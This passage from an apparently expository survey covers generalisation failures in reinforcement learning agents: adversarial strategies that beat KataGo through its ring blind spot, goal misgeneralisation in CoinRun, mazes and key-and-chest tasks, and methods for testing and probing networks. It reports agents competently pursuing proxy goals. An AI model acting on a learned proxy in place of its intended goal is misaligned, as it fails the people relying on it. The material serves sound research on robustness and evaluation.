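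The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo's network without search, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. But the adversary lost to human amateurs, so it was not a strong player in general. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have since used it to beat other leading programs.

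KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. Counting liberties shows how this could happen. Suppose each stone passes its neighbour the number of liberties found so far in that direction. In a line of stones, the counting stops at the ends and every stone gets the right total. A ring has no ends, so unless something marks the liberties as already counted, each circuit counts them again. If the ring has two liberties, three circuits in both directions give a count of 12, and a group that is two moves from capture appears safe.

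A correct method would have to recognise when a count has returned to its starting point. Rings this large are rare in ordinary games, so the simpler method almost always works. Nobody has shown that KataGo's network uses the simpler method. Wang and colleagues found that breaking a ring by changing one stone mainly affected a few channels in layer 26, and that training against the attack changed those channels in a similar way. These findings suggest a specific fault rather than a general weakness, but they don't identify the computation.

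### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where the attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested whether this defence and two others would hold against adversaries trained specifically to beat them.

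One defense alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. The researchers trained the transformer from scratch by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top human players with enough search.

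| Defence | Adversary | Positions searched per move by the defender | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 | retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | new | 512 | 81% |
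| Nine rounds of training | new | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more, but none removed the weakness. All the adversaries in the table used rings, which differed in size or in the shape of the group inside. People find these variations about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues concluded that what the network had learned about one variation did not carry over smoothly to the next.

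Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, which searched 512 positions per move. It got the network to give away two stones, and KataGo could not then recapture because the rules forbid recreating an earlier position of the whole board. The network's input marks the moves that this rule prohibits, so the information was available. Perhaps the network learned to ignore it because the rule rarely decides a game.

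### Nim, where part of the answer is no help

Large rings are an exception to a method that usually works. In the game of Nim, no approximate method works even most of the time. Players take turns removing any number of objects from one pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. To find the right move, one writes each pile in binary and checks whether each column contains an odd number of ones. For piles of 3, 4 and 5:

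| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd number of ones? | no | yes | no |

Only the twos column is odd, so the binary sum is 010, or 2. The only winning first move is to take 2 from the pile of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5 and makes every column even. Any move the opponent makes will then leave at least one column odd, and the player can respond by making every column even again, until the player takes the last object.

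Now suppose that each pile holds between 0 and 7 objects and that one of the three is hidden. Whatever the other two contain, exactly one of the eight possible sizes of the hidden pile makes the position lost for the player to move. That size is 1 if the visible piles are 4 and 5, and 5 if they are 2 and 7. When all eight sizes are equally likely, seeing the other two piles therefore doesn't change the chance that the position is lost, which stays at one in eight. In chess, by contrast, an extra queen is a good sign even to someone who can see only half the board.

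Self-play usually relies on such partial signs. A chess network that learns that queens are valuable improves the search, and the search then provides better targets for the network. In Nim, the network has to get the whole rule nearly right before its value estimates are of much use, so this cycle has little to start it. Search can solve positions with few objects left, but those solutions give the network little guidance about large positions.

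Zhou and Riis tested an AlphaZero-style program on Nim in *Impartial Games* (2022). In an impartial game, both players always have the same moves available, and a theorem relates all such games to Nim. They report that adjusting the training settings hardly helped. Neural networks are known to have difficulty learning parity (whether a number is odd or even), but Zhou and Riis argue that parity alone does not explain the problem, because several difficulties compound in self-play.

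Failure at Nim suggests that AlphaZero's success in other games depends on partial patterns being useful there, which is also when local heuristics do well. The failure is not itself evidence of shallow features, because a feature counts as shallow only if it earns reward in training.

### Why the gaps remain

The simplest explanation for the weakness in Go is that self-play contains too few relevant examples. A program that plays only against itself encounters the positions it tends to create, much as Suau and colleagues' maze agent encountered only the situations its own behavior produced. If neither side tries to surround a large ring, training does little to correct a mistake about rings. The forgotten chess puzzles seem to fit this explanation too.

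But the number of examples can't fully explain the weakness. In the nine rounds of training, KataGo played 18% of its games against an adversary that used the attack, and the final network still lost to new variations. Training on a greater variety of attacks might work better, as the diversity hypothesis from CoinRun would predict. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection could fully protect a Go program, but in their experiments, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

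An architectural limitation now looks less likely to be the main cause. The vision transformer had the same weakness and lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. Architecture may matter more in Nim, because networks are known to have difficulty with parity.

The remaining explanation is that the network's feature for the safety of a group was never general. This is compatible with a shortage of varied examples, which would explain why training didn't make the feature more general. It also fits the repeated failures against slightly different rings. Still, "shallow" may be too harsh. If the network does count liberties along a group, it measures the right thing by a method that works on most shapes, unlike a Pong agent that watches the opponent's paddle.

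The mere existence of a winning strategy against KataGo is weak evidence that its features are worse than a person's. The adversary found the strategy by playing a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. No one has attacked a person this way, but people have blind spots too. An adversary could probably find something to exploit in a human professional if it could play as many games and the professional's memory were wiped after each one.

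A novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation and apply the defense to rings of other shapes. KataGo kept losing to new variations of the attack even after extensive retraining. People may start with a similar blind spot, but they can correct it by reasoning from the rule of capture, which is the same for a ring as for any other group.

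## What failure on an altered task shows

The four views suggest different explanations when a trained agent fails on an altered task. A sceptic would say that the network never learned the relevant feature. Someone who thinks general features come from varied training would say that the training levels did not cover the new situation. Someone who thinks networks can plan might reply that an agent can plan well and still head for the wrong place. On the mixed view, the failure may expose a gap in one part of the network without showing how good the rest is. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what behaviour each predicts.

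### Three causes of failure

Suppose someone moves the coin in a CoinRun level from the far end to a ledge halfway along, and the agent doesn't collect it. The network may have no feature for coins, because it could succeed in training without one. It may have one, but the agent pursues something else, such as the end of the level. Or the image may be so unlike the training images that the network's computations break down.

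| Cause | Does the agent still play skilfully? | Does the coin affect what it does? | Does a little retraining help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coin feature | Yes | No, it collects the coin only by accident | Not much, since the network has to learn the feature |
| A different goal | Yes | Perhaps, when nothing competes with the coin | Yes, quickly |
| Breakdown on unfamiliar input | No | Unpredictably | Hard to say |

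A breakdown is usually the easiest of these to recognise, because the agent gets stuck or dies in places it used to handle. A missing feature is much harder to distinguish from a different goal, because in both cases the agent plays well but walks past the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that broke down under one change to its task and pursued a wrong goal under another. The agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, a bot often visits them in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they paired it with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, it followed the bot skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though its input included its past rewards. It scored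 far worse than a random policy. A very low score therefore does not indicate a breakdown, because an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can lose more reward than one that has stopped acting competently.

The same paper reserves the term "goal misgeneralisation" for agents that could do the intended task in the new setting. It suggests a provisional test of this: whether a little tuning teaches the agent the task quickly compared with training from scratch. This requirement would exclude an agent that needs long retraining to acquire a coin feature. The earlier study that first demonstrated the phenomenon in deep reinforcement learning had no such requirement.

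### CoinRun with the coin moved

In that earlier study, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a CoinRun agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, and the result was the same for several random seeds.

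The agent kept the difficult skills that CoinRun requires but pursued the wrong goal. It still got past enemies and obstacles to reach the end of level after level, which an agent that had stopped functioning would not do.

An agent that goes to the end of the level could be heading for the wall or just going as far right as possible. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The value function, however, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and over 950 images the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to those estimates. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, even though they shared most of their network. A researcher who had looked only at the value function would have wrongly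 concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

The raw success rate is misleading here without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that alternates at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. With so many levels, the difference of 3.63 points is probably not due to chance, but the trained agent was also better at staying alive, which could explain it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore watched the agent, and saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

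Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into the coin if it were invisible. Their agent reached the end without the coin somewhat less often than this baseline implied. The agent may have tended slightly toward the coin, although deaths on the way also lower this figure.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Randomising its position in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. The diversity hypothesis would predict this, provided that the variety breaks the link between the coin and the end of the level.

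Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the original agent lacked a coin feature or had one and pursued something else. Hilton and colleagues found coin detectors in another network trained with the coin always at the end, so this kind of training can produce them. Armstrong and colleagues, who work for a company that develops an algorithm for such problems, tested whether an agent could be retrained to get the coin. The algorithm proposed two possible rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and a person chose between them. After only 100,000 further training steps on levels with moved coins, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. Such quick improvement suggests that the agent already had most of the necessary skill, but the algorithm is proprietary, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

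There is also a question about the word "goal". Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test that compares two explanations of a path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), summed over possible goals R, and

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d), summed over "devices" d, which are fixed rules for reacting to what is in front of the agent.

Here η is the weight that each goal or device has before the path is seen. If the reward is low but the goal explanation fits better than the device explanation, the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation. They tested this in a 20 by 20 grid, using paths they had constructed to imitate each kind of behaviour. The goal explanation had a probability above 99.9% for paths that led to the goal's old location, and 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random.

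They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. The answer also depends on which devices one allows. "Go right whenever the way is clear" is a valid device, so calling the CoinRun agent's habit a goal is partly a choice of description, though the agent is clearly competent either way.

### Mazes, keys and chests

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a few exceptional levels had been enough to change what the agent learned, perhaps because the coin could be anywhere in those levels.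 In the maze, an agent that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese.

In a second maze experiment, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that was placed at random, so it could not rely on location. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. Training had not determined whether the goal was defined by colour or shape, so this result is a misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

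In the last environment, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests brings reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that show how many it is carrying. This looks like both a wrong goal and a shallow feature, because the agent pursued keys for their own sake and treated anything that looked like a key as one.

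Sometimes running the game for longer than in training is enough to make an agent fail. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a grid world in which an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around it during training. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had already experienced the game without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

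### Controlled changes of state in Amidar

The agents in these experiments kept their skills. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) found something closer to a breakdown in the Atari game Amidar. The player moves along a grid of tracks and earns points for each segment covered. Five enemies patrol the tracks, and touching one ends the episode.

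The researchers rebuilt the game so that they could set any part of its state. They distinguish between states that the agent's own play produces, states that other play could produce, and unreachable states, which no play from the usual start can produce. Unreachable states are useful because an outsider can be certain that the agent never trained on them. For example, a normal game starts with no segments filled in, so a start with one filled segment is new to any agent.

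They trained several versions of DQN and made five kinds of change to the game before play began: removing one to four enemies, moving one enemy along its path, adding a segment, filling in one to four segments, or moving the player's starting point. The last two hurt performance most. The agent mostly stood still and often finished without covering a single segment. In one example, filling in a single segment cut the reward to roughly a tenth, although it left the agent closer to completing the level.

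A wrong goal is a poor explanation for an agent that stands still. It is harder to tell whether the network lacks a feature or breaks down on unfamiliar input. To help decide, Witty and colleagues compared the activations in the network's last layer on altered tasks with those from training. If the network had been unable to tell filled segments from empty ones, the altered start would have produced much the same activations as the ordinary one. Instead, the activations differed most from those in training for the changes on which the agent did worst. This suggests a breakdown on unfamiliar input, though it is only a correlation.

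The agent had seen filled segments in every training game, so only their combination with the opening positions must have been new. The original game also starts the same way every time, with enemies on a fixed timetable, so the agent could have memorised sequences. Training with 50 random actions at the start of each episode nearly doubled the reward on all five changes.

The network's value estimates did not indicate any trouble. In ordinary play they were slightly too high or slightly too low, but in altered states they were always too high.

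### How earlier training affects the choice

Most of these studies tested agents that had trained on one task. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the training. Their agents walk through small random mazes to an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object, which made 108 agents in all.

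Each agent was then tested in 276 new environments, one for every pair of objects that can be made from four colours and six shapes. The researchers ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded whether the agent reached one object first, the other, or neither. They summarised the choices with Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. The difference between two scores gives the probability of each outcome. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' choices were therefore largely consistent, although they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training.

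In Brown and Young's tests, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. The difference may lie in the particular shapes and colours. Brown and Young's agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things. Crosses had the most influence of any feature. Black had the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Neither study supports a general rule that networks rely on colour or on shape.

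Early goals also persisted. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still went for blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger and the new one stayed weak. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model, in which the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. In the full model some features grow faster than others and affect one another, but a stripped-down version shows the idea. Let every feature start at 0, let all grow equally fast, and let the fixed level be 1:

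| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, red already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins. The remaining 0.5 is split equally between red and the cross, so the cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. The diamond keeps its value even though it no longer brings any reward.

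The full model predicted the agents' choices fairly well, with an average error of 0.151, where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.368. A version given only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, but one given both stages without their order scored 0.153. An agent's earlier training evidently affects its choices a good deal, and the order of the stages matters much less. The experiments used one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single random seed per agent.

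These results make a failure harder to interpret. An agent may follow a cue because it was part of an earlier goal, even if the cue was useless in the latest stage of training. A tester who knows only the latest stage could mistake this for random behaviour.

### How to design a test

The most basic rule is to change one variable at a time. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes two things, because it puts a coin in the middle of the level and leaves none at the end. The agent could react to either. Langosco and colleagues avoided this problem when studying the value function by comparing images from the same stage of a level with and without a coin. Witty and colleagues make a similar point about tests that begin from a position in another player's game, where so many things differ at once that the cause of a failure can't be identified.

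Making the cue conflict with the goal is usually a better test than removing the cue. When an agent fails because a familiar object has disappeared, as with the invisible opponent in Pong, any of the three causes could explain the failure. If the cue is still present but leads somewhere else, an agent using a shortcut should take one particular wrong action, so observing that action is much more specific evidence.

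A set of tests should also include both changes that ought to alter the agent's action and changes that ought not to. Repainting the corridor's walls should make no difference to an agent that collects coins, while moving the coin behind the agent should make it turn round. The agent that presses "right" five times passes the repainting test because it ignores everything. An agent that reacts to any change might pass the moved-coin test by luck.

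The altered task must be solvable. Langosco and colleagues put coins only where the agent could reach them, and Brown and Young discarded mazes with closed-off squares. Without such checks, an agent's failure to reach a coin on a ledge too high to jump to would count as evidence that it had learned the wrong goal.

Even a solvable task may be harder than it looks, so the trained agent needs a comparison. People can serve as controls, as in the HackAtari work, but Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each altered version of Amidar. These agents earned the following shares of the reward that the ordinary agent earned in the ordinary game:

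| Change to Amidar | Reward of an agent trained on it |
| --- | --- |
| Segment added | 94% |
| Player's start moved | 90% |
| Segments filled in | 77% |
| One enemy moved | 74% |
| Enemies removed | 14% |

An agent could evidently earn almost the full reward with the player's start moved, so the original agent's collapse was not due to a harder game. Even an agent trained with fewer enemies did badly, which is surprising because fewer enemies should make the game easier. Whatever the reason, a low score on that test would be weak evidence against the original agent.

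### A cue-conflict test with invented figures

Suppose a mouse has trained in mazes where the cheese always lies on a blue tile. A tester then puts the tile and the cheese in different places and runs 100 episodes. The figures are invented.

| What the mouse reaches first | Episodes | Share of all | Share of episodes with a choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue tile (the cue) | 70 | 70% | 78% |
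| Cheese (the goal) | 20 | 20% | 22% |
| Neither | 10 | 10% | – |

If the mouse were equally likely to reach either object first, the chance of it reaching the tile first in 70 or more of 90 choices would be less than one in a million. The 95% confidence interval for the tile's share of the choices is about 68% to 85%. The tester can conclude that the tile strongly affects where this mouse goes, but not that the cheese has no effect.

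To interpret the 20% for cheese, one must know how often the mouse would find the cheese by accident. The tester can make the cheese invisible and count how often the mouse crosses its square before reaching the tile. If the mouse does so in 15 of 100 episodes, the excess over this accidental rate is 5 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, which is no evidence that cheese attracts the mouse. If it does so in only 2, the excess is 18 points, more than four standard errors, so the mouse responds to cheese.

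The tester should compare the 10% of mazes in which the mouse reaches neither with how often it gets lost in ordinary mazes. If that is also 10%, the alteration hasn't made the mouse get lost more often. If it is normally 1%, the unfamiliar arrangement probably disrupts the network in some mazes. If the mouse reached neither in 70% of the altered mazes, the few remaining choices would hardly be worth comparing, and the tester should conclude that the network had broken down.

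None of this shows whether the mouse lacks a feature for cheese or just prefers the tile. Testing it with cheese and no tile can help. If the mouse now reaches the cheese in 80 of 100 mazes, against 15 when the cheese is invisible, it can detect cheese and had been choosing the tile over it. If it reaches the cheese in only 16, the result is ambiguous. The mouse may be unable to detect cheese, it may detect it but not pursue it, or a maze without a blue tile may be too unfamiliar.

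The averages can also hide a pattern. For example, the mouse might always go to the nearer object, and the tile might have been nearer in most of the mazes. Swapping the two objects in each maze would reveal this. Running one mouse for 100 episodes tests only one trained network, so a claim about the training method needs several networks trained from different random seeds.

### What a finite set of tests can establish

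No finite set of changes can prove that an agent understands its task, because some policy could pass every test in the set and fail on another. In the corridor example, a policy that goes to the coin except in corridors of exactly 17 cells would pass the tests with a moved coin and a longer corridor if neither test used a 17-cell corridor.

The reply is that each test rules out a shortcut someone can name, such as running to the wall or counting to five. The 17-cell exception needs testing only if there is a reason to think training would produce it. Experiments elsewhere in science work the same way, by ruling out explanations that would have predicted a different result.

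This reply is convincing only to the extent that people think of the right shortcuts, and nobody had thought of the ring attack on KataGo before an adversary found it. *Goal Misgeneralization* similarly argues that a great many features always stay fixed throughout training, and that designers cannot foresee which of them will change afterwards.

One remedy is to let a program search for failures, as the Go researchers did. Another is to draw the changes at random from a long list. *Goal Misgeneralization* comes close to proposing this when it calls for estimates of how many fixed features cause a wrong goal when varied. If an agent passed 59 changes drawn at random from a very long list, we could be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 5% of the list, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The agent could still rely on a shortcut that no change on the list would expose.

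## Whether information found inside the network is used

When an agent walks past a moved coin, its behaviour often can't show whether it failed to detect the coin, so researchers look for information about the coin in the network's activations. If they find it, they have to be careful about what they conclude, because "the network has learned where the coin is" can mean three things.

| Claim | Its meaning in Pong | What would support it |
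| --- | --- | --- |
| The information is present | The activations differ when the ball's height differs | Any method that recovers the height |
| It has a usable form | A weighted sum of the activations gives the height | A linear probe that beats its controls |
| It drives behaviour | Changing the recorded height moves the paddle | An intervention |

Presence is a low bar. A network without memory computes its activations from the image alone, so they can't hold more information about the ball than the image does. If X is the image, Z the activations and Y the ball's height, then

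I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information. A layer that merely copied the image would contain everything there is to know about the ball and would have done none of the work of finding it.

A network can change the form of the information it receives. Suppose one activation h records the ball's height as −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, all equally common, and the question is whether the ball is at an edge (−2 or 2). A linear classifier that receives only h can only split the scale at one point, so it can identify one edge but not both, and is right at most 80% of the time. If the next layer computes |h|, a linear classifier that receives |h| can be right every time. That layer loses information, since |h| is the same at the top and the bottom, but it makes the answer easier to extract.

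Information in a usable form may still have no effect on the action. In the chess puzzles that Leela's last layers got wrong, probes could usually still read a later move of the winning line from the network.

### Controls for probes

Suppose a probe predicts from a CoinRun network's activations whether the coin is to the left or the right, and is correct 90% of the time. If the coin is to the right in 90% of the images, always answering "right" is just as accurate. So researchers need to compare the probe's accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer, or use a measure such as F1 that gives more weight to rare answers.

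The next comparison is with an untrained network. Random filters still respond differently to different patches, so a network with random weights preserves much of the information in the image. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks shows what training contributed. Jenner and colleagues made this comparison for their probe of a future chess move and found a large difference.

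If a probe on the raw input scores as well as a probe on the network's activations, the property was already easy to read from the input, and the network didn't need to compute it. Bush and colleagues used this control in Sokoban.

To check the probe itself, the researcher reassigns the labels to the images at random and retrains the probe, which can then succeed only by memorising. A linear classifier with 256 inputs and a constant term can generally fit any yes-or-no labelling of 257 images, so a perfect score on 200 training images would be uninformative. On separate test images, the score should fall to the level of guessing.

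Consecutive images from a game are nearly identical, so if the training and test images come from the same episodes, a probe can do well by recognising the episode. Exchanging the labels of whole episodes would reveal this, but shuffling the labels image by image would not.

Anand, Racah and colleagues published a set of probing tasks with some of these baselines in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019). They used annotated program code for 22 games to find which bytes of the console's memory hold variables such as the ball's position and the score, and labelled 308 of these variables. They trained networks called encoders, without any reward, to turn each image into 256 numbers. They then froze the encoders, trained a linear classifier for each variable on 35,000 images, and tested it on 10,000 others, with no duplicates between the two sets.

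Their own encoder, ST-DIM, learns to tell pairs of consecutive images from pairs of non-consecutive ones. The table gives average F1 scores on images from random play. The last column gives the scores of an encoder trained directly on the labels, as a rough upper limit.

| Game | Most common value | Untrained encoder | ST-DIM | Trained on the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
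| Bowling | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Boxing | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Asteroids | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

In Breakout, the untrained encoder already scores 0.51, so training accounts for only part of the 0.88. In Asteroids, the score of 0.49 is close to the 0.52 reached by training on the labels. Training can also lower the score. In Freeway, the untrained encoder scores 0.50, while an encoder trained to compress and rebuild the image scores 0.01, no better than guessing the most common value. Anand and colleagues note that training to rebuild pixels does not push a network to capture the more abstract facts about a game.

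These encoders are not policy networks and never choose an action, yet the position of the ball in Breakout is easy to read from one of them. A similar score in a policy network would therefore not be evidence that the policy uses the ball's position to choose actions.

Low probe scores can also mislead. In the thesis on Heist, the game of keys and locks, probes for the direction in which the agent should move were 67% accurate in the second-last layer and 21% accurate, about chance, in the last. The thesis suggests that the information collapses as the network compresses it into its outputs. But the agent's moves come from those outputs, and it almost always won, so the last layer must have contained the direction in some form. It seems more likely that the probe failed to read it.

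### Maps of a network's activations

A probe tests only for information that a researcher has chosen to look for. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) tried to find structure without choosing it in advance. They ran trained DQNs on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and recorded the activations of the last hidden layer for 120,000 states of each game. They then used t-SNE, which places the states on a map so that those with similar activations lie close together.

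The maps showed clusters, and the researchers worked out by hand what the states in each had in common. In Breakout, the agent stayed among three clusters until it had dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers before its oxygen runs out, the clusters differed by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that a DQN divides a game into regions and learns a separate policy for each, and offered this as an explanation of its success.

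The clusters in such maps may reflect little more than similar pixels. Two Breakout screens with an open tunnel on the left look alike, and so do two successive screens, so almost any network would give them similar activations. The paper reports no comparison with a map of the raw images or of an untrained network's activations, either of which might contain the same clusters and the same paths between them.

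It does offer one piece of evidence against the worry. A bug in the game sometimes lets the ball through a tunnel that isn't quite finished. The network put these states in a separate cluster and valued them as highly as states with an open tunnel. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had learned from the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. That may be right, though an almost open tunnel also looks very much like an open one.

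In Seaquest, states with a three-digit score on the display fell in a different region of the map from states with a four-digit score, although the extra digit makes no difference to how one should play. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that DQNs rely too much on the score display. They thought this might explain why the best Breakout agents of the time scored only about 450 of a possible 896 points, since the second wall of bricks differs from the first only in the score shown above it. They proposed testing this by training an agent without the score pixels.

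### Saliency maps and the claims drawn from them

Saliency maps seem to come closer to the question of use, because they measure what affects the output. In the version by Greydanus and colleagues, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), a program blurs a small patch of the image and records how much the network's output changes, then repeats this across the whole screen. If Φ(I, i, j) is the image I with a blur around the pixel (i, j), and f gives the network's output, the saliency of that pixel is

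S(i, j) ∝ ‖f(I) − f(Φ(I, i, j))‖².

The method makes one map for the policy and another for the value function. Because of the square, neither map shows whether a patch makes an action more likely or less likely.

A bright patch on a saliency map shows that blurring that part of the image changes the network's output, so in some sense the network uses what is there. Researchers usually want to know more, such as whether the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. For 40 of these, researchers had used the map to generate an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

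Zahavy and colleagues' saliency map highlighted a diver that a Seaquest agent was shooting at. They claim that the agent notices the diver but has "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it's unclear what observation could show this to be false. They recommend stating which objects are salient, what representation the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should result, and then changing the game to test whether it does.

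A blur alters the pixels without changing the state of the game, and it produces an image that the game could never produce. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state directly, using a rebuilt version of Breakout. They took a screen where the tunnel was highly salient and reflected the bricks from left to right, which moved the tunnel to the other side. If the network had a general feature for tunnels, the bright patch on the saliency map should have moved with the tunnel, but it didn't. The conclusion was the same when they also reflected the ball and paddle to keep their positions relative to the tunnel.

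This is a strong reason not to treat the original saliency map as proof that the agent aims at tunnels in general. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the agent learned anything about tunnels, because the experiment measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that always digs on the same side might well aim at tunnels only there.

Saliency methods also need checking. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on agents for four games. They tested whether each method's maps depend on the agent's learned weights. If a map looks the same after the weights are scrambled, it describes the image rather than the agent. They also degraded the input to test how faithfully each map reflects the agent's reasoning. The best choice of method depended on the situation, so one map from one method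 is weak evidence for a claim.

In the more recent *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues used saliency with some of these checks built in. They added up the saliency of the pixels belonging to each object to get the share of the network's "attention" on the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. They measured these shares throughout training, on a fixed set of images, for ten Breakout agents from each of four algorithms.

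Early in training, all the agents' attention moved towards the ball and paddle before their scores improved. Later, the bricks' share of attention rose to about 60% in agents trained with DQN or a variant called QR-DQN, but stayed near 20% in agents trained with PPO or A2C, a close relative of A3C. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks, had little effect on any of the agents.

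The control makes this much better evidence than a saliency map alone. It also bears on Zahavy and colleagues' suspicion about the score, but only a little, because recolouring the digits doesn't remove or change them. The difference had not shown up in game scores either, since QR-DQN scored about 400 points, as did A2C and PPO. The failure after recolouring the bricks is a sign of shallowness, because their colour stays the same throughout training and a person could play without relying on that. Attention to the bricks isn't a sign of shallowness in itself, since they matter in Breakout.

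Beylier and colleagues found a similar link in a version of Pong with a second ball that never brought any reward. Trained agents still paid some attention to the useless ball, and when forced to choose between the balls, they sometimes played it. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preferences. In both games, the saliency figures suggested what to test, and the researchers tested it by changing the game.

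### Blinding a network to buzzsaws

An ablation acts on the network instead of the image. The team that found object detectors in the CoinRun network used one to check their labels. They had a direction v in the third layer, a list of 32 numbers, that seemed to detect buzzsaws. To remove it, they used the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²,

where I is now the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. Multiplying the activations by P subtracts whatever part of them lies along v and keeps the rest. For example, let v = (3, 4) and let the activations be (10, 5). The part along v is 2 × (3, 4) = (6, 8), so P leaves (4, −3), and 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Nothing of v remains.

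The researchers built P into the weights of the following layer, so that this layer no longer responded to v anywhere on the screen. Since v was close to a single channel, the edit was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel. They made a second edit for enemies moving left and ran every version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

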